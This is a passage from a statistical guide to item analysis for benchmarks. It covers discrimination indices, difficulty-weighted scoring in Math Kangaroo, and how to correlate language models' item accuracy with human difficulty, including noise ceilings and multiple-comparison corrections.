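An item that nearly everyone solves cannot have a high D, because there are too few wrong answers to separate the groups. To find the exact limit, let p be the average of the two groups' shares of correct answers, so the shares add up to 2p.

p_top + p_bottom = 2p

D = p_top - p_bottom

Substituting p_bottom = 2p - p_top gives D = 2p_top - 2p. The top group's share can't be more than 1, so D can't be more than 2 - 2p, or 2(1 - p). Substituting p_top = 2p - p_bottom instead gives D = 2p - 2p_bottom, and since the bottom group's share can't be less than 0, D can't be more than 2p. Swapping the groups gives the same limits for negative values. Together:

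|D| ≤ 2 min(p, 1 - p)

In this formula, |D| is D without its sign, and min means the smaller of the two numbers. For an item with p = 0.9, the limit is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The shares of the top and bottom groups that answer correctly must add up to 1.8, so even if the whole top group succeeds, 80% of the bottom group must succeed too. D can reach 1 only when p = 0.5.

The limit on D is higher if p is calculated from all examinees. Tristan Lopez gives it as (1 - p) / 0.27 for easy items and p / 0.27 for hard ones, and D can reach 1 when p is between 0.27 and 0.73. For p = 0.9, the limit is 0.37. If 20 of the 200 examinees fail the item and all 20 are in the bottom group, 34 of the 54 people in that group still answer correctly, so D = 1 - 0.63 = 0.37. The limit based on the average of the two groups is the same, because that average is 0.81 here, not 0.9.

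Some guides correct for this by dividing D by its limit. Cal State East Bay's *Discriminative Item Analysis* calls the result "discriminating efficiency". For item A, the limit is 0.69, so the efficiency is 0.50 / 0.69 = 0.73. An item with p = 0.9 and D = 0.15 has about the same efficiency, 0.75.

### Judging Ebel's cut-offs

The best-known standards for D come from Robert Ebel, an educational testing specialist. In 1954, he called values of 0.40 and above high and values below 0.20 low when D compares the top and bottom 27% of scorers (Linacre, 2002, *Item Discrimination Indices*). Guides usually add a boundary at 0.30 between good items and those that need improvement. By these standards, item A is very good and item B is poor.

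An item with p = 0.9 across the two groups can't have a D above 0.20 even if it works perfectly, and an item can't reach 0.40 unless p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Sound items can have a low D even when these limits allow a higher one. The item response theory formula shows this if we assume, for simplicity, that everyone in the top group has an ability of 1.2, everyone in the bottom group has an ability of -1.2, and nobody guesses. An item with a = 1 and b = 0 then has success rates of 0.77 and 0.23, so D = 0.54. An easier item with a = 1 and b = -2.5 has success rates of 0.98 and 0.79, so D = 0.19. By Ebel's cut-offs, the first item is very good and the second is poor, although their curves are equally steep.

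Dividing D by its limit overcorrects in this example. The efficiency is 0.54 for the first item and 0.80 for the second, so the second, easier item now looks much better. Comparing an item with others of similar difficulty is safer. The University of Delaware guide has teachers arrange their D values in columns by p, which makes this comparison easy.

Whether this bias matters depends on the purpose of the test. Gordon gave it as a reason for D's popularity, because a designer who selects items by D automatically drops the very easy and very hard ones. But for a benchmark builder checking whether an item is sound, a low D on a very easy or very hard item isn't evidence of a fault.

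D also depends on the examinees. Tristan Lopez points out that it will be low whenever they are similar in ability or the item is far from their level. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that average discrimination in Cambridge English reading tests, measured as a correlation with total score, was 0.414 at the intermediate level, B1, and 0.239 at the most advanced level, C2. The items also differ between levels, so the examinees may not account for all of the gap. Still, a single cut-off for both levels would reject far more of the advanced items.

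Other sources use different cutoffs. *Item analysis* (2024), a study of a medical exam, called a D of 0.35 excellent and 0.25 good, while Florida State University tells its teachers that 0.3 is good and 0.6 very good. These cutoffs are rules of thumb, and zero is the only boundary with a clear meaning.

### The item-rest correlation

D ignores the middle 92 examinees. The item-rest correlation, which is the correlation between success on an item and the score on all the other items, uses everyone. For an item scored 0 or 1, the formula is:

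r = (M₁ - M₀) / s × √(p(1 - p))

M₁ is the average score on the other items among people who got this item right, M₀ is the same average among those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of everyone's scores on the other items. Suppose that on a 50-item exam, people who got item A right average 32 on the other 49 items, people who got it wrong average 25, and s is 8. Then r = (32 − 25)/8 × 0.477 = 0.42.

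The analyst leaves the item out of the total score because the item would otherwise be partly correlated with itself. On a test of 25 unrelated items of equal difficulty, each item would still have a correlation of 0.20 with the total score. D has the same problem if people are ranked by a total that includes the item, so on a short test it is better to rank them separately for each item by their scores on the other items.

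The correlation is usually more precise than D. Gelman and Park, in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, calculated that comparing the top and bottom quarters or thirds has 80% to 90% of the efficiency of a regression on everyone's data when scores are uniformly or normally distributed. At 80% efficiency, a D from 200 examinees is about as precise as a full analysis of 160.

Examiners adopted D because they had to do item analysis by hand. Gordon noted in 1976 that most teachers had neither computers nor much time. Fan (1952), in *Note on Construction of an Item Analysis Table*, had prepared a table for ETS in which an analyst could look up an item's difficulty and correlation from the proportions of the top and bottom 27% who answered it correctly. An analyst with a computer has little reason to discard the middle scorers. D is still useful for explaining results to people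 without statistical training and for comparing them with published values.

D and an item's correlation with the total score usually lead to similar conclusions about the item, as Linacre found by plotting both for the items in an old exam. But their values are not interchangeable. For right-or-wrong items in Metsämuuronen's data, the correlation averaged 0.47, while D averaged 0.53 with 27% groups. The University of Texas at Austin still applies the limits of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 to the correlation, which makes them stricter for items of medium difficulty. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history questions, also uses a correlation but rates an item as good from 0.30 and poor only below 0.10.

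The correlation is also limited on very easy and very hard items. Metsämuuronen gives an example with 15 people in which the three lowest scorers fail an item and the other 12 get it right. The item separates weak from strong scorers perfectly, but the correlation is only 0.66 and D is 0.75. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma avoids this problem. It uses every pair of people with different scores in which only one got the item right. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the higher scorer was right minus the share in which the lower scorer was right, which is 1 in the example. Gamma or a similar measure is worth computing when p is below 0.20 or above 0.80, where Metsämuuronen advises against D.

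### Why a high D cannot validate a test

D and the item-rest correlation both use scores from the test itself to separate strong test-takers from weak ones. They therefore show whether an item is consistent with the rest of the test, but not whether the test measures what it is meant to measure.

Suppose an exam has 50 items on price cuts and rises, and the answer key is wrong on 49 of them because the author has a misconception about percentages. Pupils with the same misconception get the highest scores. They miss the one item with a correct key, while pupils who understand percentages get it right, so that item has a strongly negative D. A designer who deletes items with a negative D would remove the only valid one, and the test would look more consistent.

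Few exams are that bad, but a milder version of the problem is common. If every problem on an algebra test is wordy, all the items may have a high D partly because they all measure reading. As the University of Delaware warns its students, teachers "almost never have proof that the total score is valid", so an item that agrees with the total score isn't necessarily valid.

A good item can have a low D if it tests something different from most of the benchmark. If a benchmark has 40 algebra items and 10 diagram items, for example, the total score mostly reflects algebra, so good diagram items may have a low D. One solution is to rank people by their scores on the diagram items alone. Liu calculated discrimination both ways, using the total for each part of the English test and the total for the whole test.

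Selecting items by D alone can change what a test covers. Gordon describes a 1964 study by Cox and a 1974 study by Kwansa in which the resulting tests no longer fairly represented the original pool of items. In Kwansa's mathematics test, some skills disappeared and others were heavily overrepresented. Linacre points out that a very high D can also mean that an item repeats others and so adds little information.

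Defining the groups by something other than the test score avoids this circularity. Ebel suggested giving the items to experts in the subject and to novices, since nearly all experts should succeed on a sound item and nearly all novices should fail. Gordon tried this with 240 true-false items and 60 multiple-choice items on educational measurement, along with a third method that compared students before and after a course. The expert-novice index was significantly related to D for both kinds of item, but no two of the three indices shared more than 45% of their variance, so they often disagreed about which items were best. On the exam on price changes, experts would be marked wrong on the 49 items with wrong keys and right on the other one, which would reveal the faulty keys.

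## Weighting items by difficulty blocks

Difficulty and discrimination indices come from people's answers, but contest organizers have to set each item's points before anyone takes the test. They sort the items into blocks they expect to be easy, medium or hard, and give more points for items in the harder blocks.

Math Kangaroo divides its items into three equal blocks, worth 3, 4 and 5 points per item, according to Math Kangaroo USA's *Math Kangaroo Scoring*. Children in grades 1 to 4 get 24 items, so their maximum score is 8 × 3 + 8 × 4 + 8 × 5 = 96. Older children get 30 items and can score up to 120. *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* describes the 3-point items as those that seem easy for the grade, such as single-step problems for first graders. Items worth more points may need several steps of reasoning or a search through all possible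 solutions.

The Catalan contest, which supplied the problems for *M3Kang*, deducts points for wrong answers, unlike the American one. *M3Kang* made its models answer every item, so to compare students with them, it gave each student one point per correct answer and a fifth of a point per blank. This score ignores the difficulty blocks. The earlier study ranked models against children by the official weighted score, so the two sets of rankings aren't directly comparable.

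### Checking the blocks against people's results

The organizers assign items to blocks by expected difficulty. These expectations are worth checking against p, the proportion of test takers who answered each item correctly, because the test developers in Bejar's study predicted item statistics poorly. The check requires p for every item on a single grade's exam, since p values from different grades aren't comparable.

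The average p should fall from the 3-point block to the 5-point block. Suppose the averages on a 30-item exam are 0.78, 0.61 and 0.42. The blocks are in the right order, but individual items may still be in the wrong block. With ten items per block, there are 300 pairs of items from different blocks, and the analyst can count the pairs in which the item from the easier block has the higher p. If there are 255 such pairs, the blocks order 85% of pairs correctly, compared with about 50% if the organizers had sorted the items at random. The exceptions are worth checking, because a 3-point item with p = 0.35 may contain a trap or have a wrong key, and a 5-point item with p = 0.80 may have an answer that children can find by trying the options.

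If the 5-point items come last, some of the agreement between blocks and p may simply come from children running out of time.

Benchmark builders often compare difficulty labels with models' results instead of people's. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and vocabulary, median model accuracy was 58% on items that human annotators had labeled easy, 50% on medium items and 54% on hard ones. Models did worse on syntax items as the labeled difficulty rose, but they sometimes did better on hard items about word forms than on medium ones.

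*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark on Indian financial regulations whose annotators sorted 406 items into three difficulty levels by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models, with the sharpest drop being Gemini 2.5 Pro's, from 83.1% to 68.8%. Three accuracies can come in six orders, so if the labels were unrelated to difficulty, we would still expect about two of the twelve models to show a steady fall by chance, which is close to the three observed. The models' results also aren't independent, because all twelve answered the same items. Only 64 items were labeled hard, so each model's accuracy on them has a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

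The researchers took this as evidence about the labels, which is reasonable if the labels are supposed to predict how hard items are for models. But it doesn't show that the annotators misjudged what people find hard. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that labels based on human judgment, such as the five levels in MATH, mainly reflect how hard the items seem to people.

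### What the points do to a score

With three equal blocks worth 3, 4 and 5 points per item, the weighted score is:

weighted score = (3 × easy + 4 × medium + 5 × hard) / 12

To calculate the weighted score, the success rates on the easy, medium and hard blocks are multiplied by 3, 4 and 5, and the sum is divided by 12. Someone who solves 90% of the easy items, 60% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones has an unweighted score of 60% and a weighted score of (2.7 + 2.4 + 1.5) / 12 = 55%. If the success rates are 30%, 60% and 90% instead, the unweighted score is still 60%, but the weighted score is 65%.

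Subtracting the unweighted score, which is the plain average of the three rates, leaves a simple rule:

weighted score - unweighted score = (hard - easy) / 12

The medium block drops out. Even someone who solves every easy item and no hard ones loses only 8.3 percentage points to the weighting.

The rule lets us calculate the difference between each model's success rates on 5-point and 3-point items, which the 2024 study did not publish. On the grade 11 and 12 contests from 2020 to 2024, GPT-4o scored 50% unweighted and 48.5% weighted. Multiplying the difference of -1.5 percentage points by 12 gives -18, so its success rate was about 18 percentage points lower on the 5-point items than on the 3-point items. The table applies the same calculation to the other models.

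| Model, grades 11–12 | Unweighted | Weighted | Hard minus easy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 48.5% | -18 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 44.0% | 41.0% | -36 |
| GPT-4v | 43.3% | 40.8% | -30 |
| Gemini-Pro | 41.3% | 38.3% | -36 |
| Gemini-Flash | 36.7% | 34.3% | -29 |

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's higher weighted scores mean it solved high-point problems more often than the other models did. A high weighted score alone does not show this. A model with success rates of 100%, 80% and 30%, from the easiest block to the hardest, gets a weighted score of 64%, while one with 40%, 50% and 60% gets 52%, although the second model solves twice as many of the hard items.

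For these grades, the researchers' conclusion is probably right anyway. GPT-4o had the highest overall accuracy and the smallest drop from easy to hard items. If each model's success rate on medium items was midway between its other two rates, GPT-4o solved about 41% of the 5-point items and no other model solved more than about 28%. But GPT-4o did worse on hard items than on easy ones, which lowered its weighted score. With only 50 items per block, the standard error of its 18-point drop is about 10 points, so the true drop could be close to zero.

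Some AI benchmarks use much steeper weights. *PolyMath* (2025), a multilingual mathematics benchmark, weights its four levels 1, 2, 4 and 8, on the grounds that it would be unfair to count a low-level problem as much as a top-level one. A model with success rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% averages 50% but gets a weighted score of 35%. The top level carries more than half of the total weight. If the success rates at all four levels are equally precise, these weights raise the score's standard error by 23%, compared with only 2% for Math Kangaroo's weights. The 23% increase is equivalent to discarding a third of the problems.

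### When weights change a ranking

Research on tests for people has mostly found that item weights make little difference. *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites* (Childs, Elgie and colleagues, 2004) quotes a 1970 review in which Wang and Stanley concluded that, when a test has many positively correlated items, the correlation between two randomly weighted totals "rapidly approaches unity". Brown cites the same review for the view that weighting items is not worth the trouble in practice.

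In Math Kangaroo, for example, the weighted and unweighted totals would correlate at 0.98 even if the 30 items were uncorrelated, assuming that all items have the same variance. With an average correlation of 0.15 between items, the totals would correlate at 0.997. Children who do well on the easy items tend to do well on the hard ones too, so both totals rank them in nearly the same order.

Childs and colleagues tried three sets of weights on two versions of a ninth-grade mathematics test in Ontario, each taken by about 1,200 pupils. They weighted the items by type (multiple-choice, short-answer and longer written problems), not by difficulty. The weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.974 or higher, even when the written problems made up 80% of the total. Two of the sets made the scores slightly less reliable, increasing the average standard error by 4% to 12% compared with the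 set closest to the test's original design.

Weights can make scores more precise, but difficulty is the wrong basis for them. Childs and colleagues cite Lord, who showed in 1980 that the best weight for a right-or-wrong item is its discrimination, the a in the item response theory formula given earlier. If an item is so hard that everyone guesses, strong and weak examinees do equally well on it, and giving it 5 points adds more luck to the total.

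One simulation study, *The Effect of Item Weighting on Reliability and Validity*, did find a benefit from weights that depend on difficulty. It added a bonus to an item's score if the examinee's average score plus the item's p came to at least 1, and the scores then fit the intended statistical model better. But this rule makes each item score depend partly on the examinee's average score, which makes the items agree more with one another. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the rule itself, and the study is not good evidence for fixed point values like Math Kangaroo's.

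Wang and Stanley concluded that weights matter most when a total combines only a few measures that are not closely related. A benchmark that adds a score for text problems to a score for diagram problems may fit that description. If model A scores 80% on text and 40% on diagrams, and model B scores 60% on both, they tie with equal weights, but any other weights put one of them ahead. The choice of weights then depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Childs and colleagues describe a case from Rudner (2001) in which the less reliable part of a test was more closely related to the outcome of interest, so the most reliable total was not necessarily the most valid one.

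Weights also matter at the top of a contest, where scores are very close. Children who each miss one of 30 items would tie on an unweighted score, but on the official scale they get 117, 116 or 115 points, depending on which block the missed item was in. Math Kangaroo USA puts the twenty highest scores in each grade on its national winner list, so a single point can change a child's place.

The limited evidence from AI benchmarks is similar. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, weighting by estimated difficulty changed the average accuracy of 25 models from 45.30% to 45.25% and slightly reduced the variation between runs. *RankLLM* (2026), which gives models more credit for harder items, reports that some closely matched models changed order in simulations, with a Kendall's tau of 0.85. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair, and if there are no ties, 0.85 means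 that about 7.5% of pairs switched order.

If a benchmark has no difficulty blocks, its designers can calculate weights from the results. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes weighting each item by 1 divided by the share of all models' attempts that solved it. An item with a 10% solve rate then counts nine times as much as one with a 90% solve rate. This method rewards success on hard items but also gives more weight to faulty ones. For example, the wrong key on the invented price item lowers its solve rate from 70% to 30%, which would more than double its weight.

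### Two codings with opposite signs

An analyst can also treat the blocks as a rough three-level difficulty measure and correlate it with a model's answers. This requires a number for each block, and the two Math Kangaroo studies used opposite scales. *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* coded easy, medium and hard items as 1.0, 0.66 and 0.33, while *M3Kang* coded them as 0.33, 0.66 and 1.0.

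Suppose a model takes a six-item test with two items in each block. It solves both easy items, one medium item and no hard ones.

| Block | Model's answers | Higher code means easier | Higher code means harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 1, 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Hard | 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Correlation | | 0.82 | -0.82 |

The model's behavior is the same in both columns. The 2024 study used Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the codes themselves, while *M3Kang* used Spearman's rank correlation, in which tied items share a rank. Both methods give 0.82 or -0.82 here, so the sign changes only because of the codes.

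The 2024 study calls its code a "difficulty score", although a higher value means an easier item. The web page for its data, *SMART-840 Dataset*, describes the measure as a test of whether problems worth more points are also harder for models. With this coding, a positive correlation means that they are, whereas in *M3Kang* a negative correlation does. *M3Kang* also reports correlations with p, where a positive value means that models do better on the items people find easier. A model that struggles on the same items as people should therefore get a positive number in one part of the *M3Kang* results table and a negative number in another. *M3Kang* reports that its results did not match the earlier study's. Anyone comparing the block correlations has to reverse the signs in one of the studies first.

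The size of a block correlation is also easy to misread. For equal blocks with evenly spaced codes, where a higher code means an easier item, Pearson's correlation is:

r = (easy - hard) / √(6A(1 - A))

A is the model's overall accuracy. Success rates of 90%, 60% and 30% on the easy, medium and hard blocks give r = 0.60 / √(6 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.50, although the model is three times as likely to solve an easy item as a hard one. Even a model that solves every easy item and nothing else gets only 0.87. GPT-4o's 18-point drop in grades 11 and 12 gives 0.15, the value the 2024 study published. If researchers also publish the success rate for each block, readers can see such a drop directly, whether the blocks are coded from easy to hard or from hard to easy.

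## Correlating human item statistics with model accuracy

Difficulty blocks have only three levels, but an analyst who knows every item's difficulty index can check whether a model's accuracy falls gradually as items get harder for people. The correlation is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because luck keeps it well below 1 even for a model whose probability of answering each item correctly equals the proportion of examinees who did.

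### The procedure

1. Make a table with one row per item, and check that the model gets the same wording, answer options and pictures as people did.
2. Compute p for every item from one group of examinees, treating blanks the same way throughout.
3. Run the model on each item several times, starting a new session each time, and record the share of correct answers.
4. Rank the items by p, and rank them again by the model's accuracy.
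5. Correlate the two rankings.
6. Calculate an interval for the correlation.

Cost usually limits the number of runs. *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* ran GPT-4o about five times and Gemini only twice, and *M3Kang* averaged three runs. One run can be misleading, since GPT-4o's accuracy on the items for grades 1 and 2 had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs. Repeating a run only helps if the answers can vary, so the analyst shouldn't turn off the model's random sampling.

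Models can fail an item for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. In the 2024 study, they sometimes refused to answer because they mistook a puzzle picture for a security issue, and the researchers counted those items as unsolved. This is reasonable for an accuracy score but adds noise to a correlation. It is better to record refusals and unreadable answers separately and calculate the correlation with and without them.

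### Eight items worked through

Suppose a model answers eight invented items ten times each. Rank 1 is the easiest item.

| Item | Human p | Correct in 10 runs | Human rank | Model rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 9 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
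| 7 | 0.43 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The model solved items 2 and 4 equally often. They share ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5. The squared differences add up to 13.5, and the textbook formula for Spearman's rho, with n as the number of items, gives:

rho = 1 - 6 × 13.5 / (n(n² - 1)) = 1 - 81 / 504 = 0.839

This shortcut is exact only when there are no ties. The general method, which statistical software uses, is to calculate Pearson's correlation between the two columns of ranks. Here it gives 0.838. One tie makes almost no difference, but three runs per item allow only four possible accuracies, so a 30-item exam would have many ties.

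For the interval, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed an improved standard error. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives the 95% limits in this form:

limits = tanh(arctanh(rho) ± 1.96 × √((1 + rho²/2) / (n - 3)))

The function arctanh stretches the scale near -1 and 1, where correlations are compressed, and tanh reverses the transformation. For the eight items, the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.98, so the true correlation is probably positive but could be weak or almost perfect.

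More runs would make each accuracy more precise, but only more items would make the interval much narrower. The formula also treats the items as independent. In the Cambridge reading tests, the 793 items belong to 120 sets of passages and questions, and a model that misreads a passage may fail several items at once. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* accounts for this with a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole sets with replacement 1,000 times and recalculates the correlation each time. The middle 95% of these correlations form the interval.

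### Choosing between Spearman, Pearson and Kendall

Spearman's rho depends only on the order of the items, so it stays the same if an analyst converts p to delta. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* because shifts in scale don't affect it and it works for both numerical difficulty values and labels such as easy, medium and hard.

Pearson's correlation, which is 0.82 for the eight items, also uses the size of the gaps between values. It is the natural choice with only one run, because ranking a column of 0s and 1s adds no information. It also matches the benchmark derived below. However, one item with an extreme p can affect it greatly.

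Kendall's tau is the easiest to explain. The eight items form 28 pairs. The human and model results put the two items in the same order of difficulty in 23 pairs and in opposite orders in 4. In the remaining pair, the model's accuracy is the same on both items. The version of tau that adjusts for ties is (23 - 4) / √(28 × 27) = 0.69. This is lower than rho for the same data, so a tau from one study isn't comparable with a rho from another. Tau is a good choice for short exams and for results with many ties.

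Coarse scales also lower rho. *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* started from two normally distributed variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to a rho of 0.48. Sorting each variable into five categories, very uneven in size for one of the variables, reduced rho to 0.42. A model's per-item accuracies fall into similarly uneven categories when it has only a few runs or solves most items every time.

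### What correlation to expect from a model that matches people

Suppose a model has the same chance of solving each item as a child picked at random. It solves an item with p = 0.9 nine times out of ten and an item with p = 0.3 three times out of ten. Each item is exactly as difficult for the model as for the children, but in a single run each result is 0 or 1, and many of the results depend on chance.

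A correlation is the covariance of two quantities, which measures how far they rise and fall together, divided by both standard deviations. Luck is unrelated to p, so the covariance between the model's results and p is simply the variance of p, or SD(p)². The results are 0s and 1s with the same average as p, written p̄, so their standard deviation is √(p̄(1 - p̄)). Therefore:

expected correlation = SD(p)² / (SD(p) × √(p̄(1 - p̄))) = SD(p) / √(p̄(1 - p̄))

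Children in the 2024 Math Kangaroo study solved 64% of the items on average. The study doesn't report the standard deviation of p, but 0.17 is a plausible value, which would put about two thirds of the items between 0.47 and 0.81. With that value, even this perfectly matched model would get a weak-looking correlation of 0.17 / 0.48 = 0.35 on average.

Averaging k independent runs removes some of the luck:

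expected correlation = SD(p) / √(SD(p)² + (p̄(1 - p̄) - SD(p)²) / k)

| Runs averaged | Expected correlation if SD(p) = 0.17 | Expected correlation if SD(p) = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The last column shows the effect of a narrow range of difficulty, which is common in exams. Two studies can therefore report correlations of 0.35 and 0.17 for models that match people equally well. Each correlation needs a reference value calculated from its own exam and number of runs.

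Luck affects p too. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, state the general rule from classical test theory that the correlation between observed and true scores equals the square root of the observed scores' reliability. When SD(p) = 0.17, errors in p lower the expected correlation by only about 2% with 200 examinees, but by 14% with 20. With 20 people and 20 runs, the benchmark correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.74.

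Researchers often call this limit the noise ceiling. Re Depaolini and Hasson estimated it for people's ratings of images by randomly splitting 25 participants into groups of 12 and 13, correlating the groups' average ratings, and correcting for the smaller size of each group. They repeated the split 20 times. The estimate needs another step if some items have more respondents than others. The items in *SCRIBE* (2026) had between 8 and 20 ratings each, so the researchers repeatedly drew equal numbers of ratings before comparing models with people.

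### A real child as the standard

The benchmark of 0.86 for 20 runs applies only if the model's answers vary by chance from run to run. Many models give the same answer to an item nearly every time, so more runs add almost nothing. The correlation may then stay near 0.35 even if the model's failure rates on easy and hard items exactly match the children's.

A real child would have the same problem, since they would make many of the same mistakes if they retook the exam. Averaged over all the children, the covariance between one child's answers and p is again the variance of p, so a typical child should also have a correlation of about 0.35 or slightly more. It is therefore fairer to compare a consistent model with one child than with the average of many children.

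*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) compares automatic ratings of language learners' fluency with the consensus of 80 trained raters. A perfect model's ratings could reach a correlation of at most 0.99 with the consensus, while a single rater's reached only 0.62. The researchers warn against mistaking the upper bound for a human score.

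An analyst who has the children's full response matrix doesn't need the formula. A better method is to correlate each child's answers with the p values from all the other children, and see where the model's correlation falls among the children's. Few benchmark builders have this matrix, because contests usually release only the p values.

A single run can also have a correlation above 0.35. If p follows a bell curve, a model that solves the easiest 64% of the items and fails the rest has a correlation of about 0.78. Its failures follow human difficulty much more closely than any one child's are likely to.

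### How many items the comparison needs

A correlation is significant at the 5% level if unrelated rankings would produce one at least as strong, positive or negative, less than 5% of the time. For short exams, the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* lists the smallest significant values. For longer ones, a standard approximation is 1.98 / √(1.98² + n - 2), where n is the number of questions.

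| Items | Smallest significant correlation | Chance that a true correlation of 0.35 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.54 | about 20% |
| 30 | 0.36 | about 50% |
| 120 | 0.18 | about 98% |
| 150 | 0.16 | about 99% |

With 14 items and one run, a study would fail to find a significant correlation about four times out of five, even for a model that perfectly matches people. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that a model differs from people, though it would be much stronger evidence with 120 items.

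*M3Kang* correlated seven models' accuracy with four human statistics on eight exams, for a total of 224 correlations. Even if none of these relationships were real, about 11 would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method deals with this by limiting the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. The analyst sorts the m tests by p-value, from smallest to largest, and compares the k-th p-value with a limit of 0.05 × k / m. The last test that meets its limit passes, along with every test before it. *MediaPipe-Based Activity Analysis by Healthcare Professionals*, for example, applied the method to 91 Spearman correlations. With 56 correlations on exams of 14 items, a strong correlation would have to exceed 0.77 to pass if it were the only one.

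Picking the best result causes a similar problem. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* asked 42 models, with four prompts each, to predict how well items discriminate among people. The best of the 168 combinations had a correlation of 0.172, with an interval of 0.109 to 0.242, but the researchers note that they found it by comparing all 168. Its correlation on new items would probably be lower. Choosing the model and prompt in advance avoids this problem.

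Similar correlations from several models are not independent evidence, because an unusual set of 14 items can shift them all in the same direction.

### Pooling exams from different grades

Combining exams gives more items but can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose p averages 0.75 on an exam for younger children and 0.55 on an exam for older ones, with the same number of items and an SD of 0.15 in each. A model solves 40% of the younger children's items, because many of them depend on pictures, and 80% of the older children's. Its successes are unrelated to p within each exam, but the expected correlation from one run across both exams is -0.23.

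Pooling items from different levels can also raise a correlation. When *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* gave GPT-5.5 four example items with their discrimination values, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.263 with the real values across all the Cambridge tests. Among items at the same level of English, the average was only 0.038. The model had learned that discrimination differs between levels, but it hadn't learned which items within a level discriminate best.

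To avoid this, the researchers ranked the items separately within each level, put the ranks on a common scale and combined them. The resulting correlation is the average of the separate rank correlations, weighted by the number of items in each level. The same method works for school grades. An analyst should still publish the separate correlations, since a positive correlation in one grade and a negative one in another may average to zero.

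### Models that solve almost everything

If a model answers every item correctly, its correlation with p is undefined because its results don't vary. Recording the correlation as zero would be a mistake. In the 2024 Math Kangaroo study, for example, OpenAI's o1-preview solved all the text-only items for grades 1 to 4.

A model with one failure is hardly more informative. If it solves 29 of 30 items and fails only the one that people find hardest, rho is 0.31, which is below the significance threshold of 0.36. If it instead fails only the one that people find easiest, rho is -0.31. The result depends on one item, which could have a wrong answer key.

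The expected correlation falls before a model's accuracy reaches 100%. Suppose a model has 95% accuracy, and its odds of success on each item (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are the children's odds multiplied by a constant. The order of item difficulty is then the same for the model and the children, but the model's results from one run should have a correlation of only about 0.18 with p, compared with 0.35 for a model at the children's level.

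Li and colleagues treated 21 models as a class of examinees and found many items that nearly all of them solved. On the US medical licensing exam, 75.6% of the items were solved by at least 90% of the models, and the correlation between model difficulty and human difficulty was only 0.13. On SAT Math, the figures were 54.6% and 0.39. But a shortage of model failures can't fully explain the weak correlations, because only 35.6% of the Cambridge reading items were this easy for models and the correlation was still just 0.31.

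Weaker models provide more failures to analyze, though their results may not apply to stronger ones. Researchers can also measure effort instead of success. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took to decide content moderation dilemmas, and found a positive correlation for every model. Reasoning length still varies when all the answers are correct, but it measures something different from accuracy, since a model can reason at length about an item it never gets wrong.

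### Why correlations with D mislead

Some researchers also correlate model accuracy with the human discrimination index, D. *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* did this to test whether a model behaves like a strong or weak learner. The correlations were mostly negative, which the paper interpreted as a sign that models find less discriminating items easier, perhaps because the answers to those items are recognizable without much reasoning.

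Difficulty alone can produce the same result, because above p = 0.5 the maximum possible D falls as items get easier. The table below extends the earlier item response theory example to four items with equally steep curves.

| p, average of the two groups | D |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.88 | 0.19 |

If a model is more accurate on easier items, its accuracy has a rank correlation of -1 with D here. This correlation reflects the items' difficulty, not a particular weakness on items that require reasoning, because all four items separate strong from weak examinees as well as their difficulty allows.

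Real data are less regular, but the effect is easy to calculate. If D has no connection with the model's success except through p, the expected correlation between the model and D is the product of two others:

r(model, D) = r(model, p) × r(p, D)

For example, if the correlations on the right are 0.30 and -0.50, the correlation between the model and D should be -0.15. To see whether anything is left after allowing for p, the analyst can calculate a partial correlation:

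partial r = (r(model, D) - r(model, p) × r(p, D)) / √((1 - r(model, p)²) × (1 - r(p, D)²))

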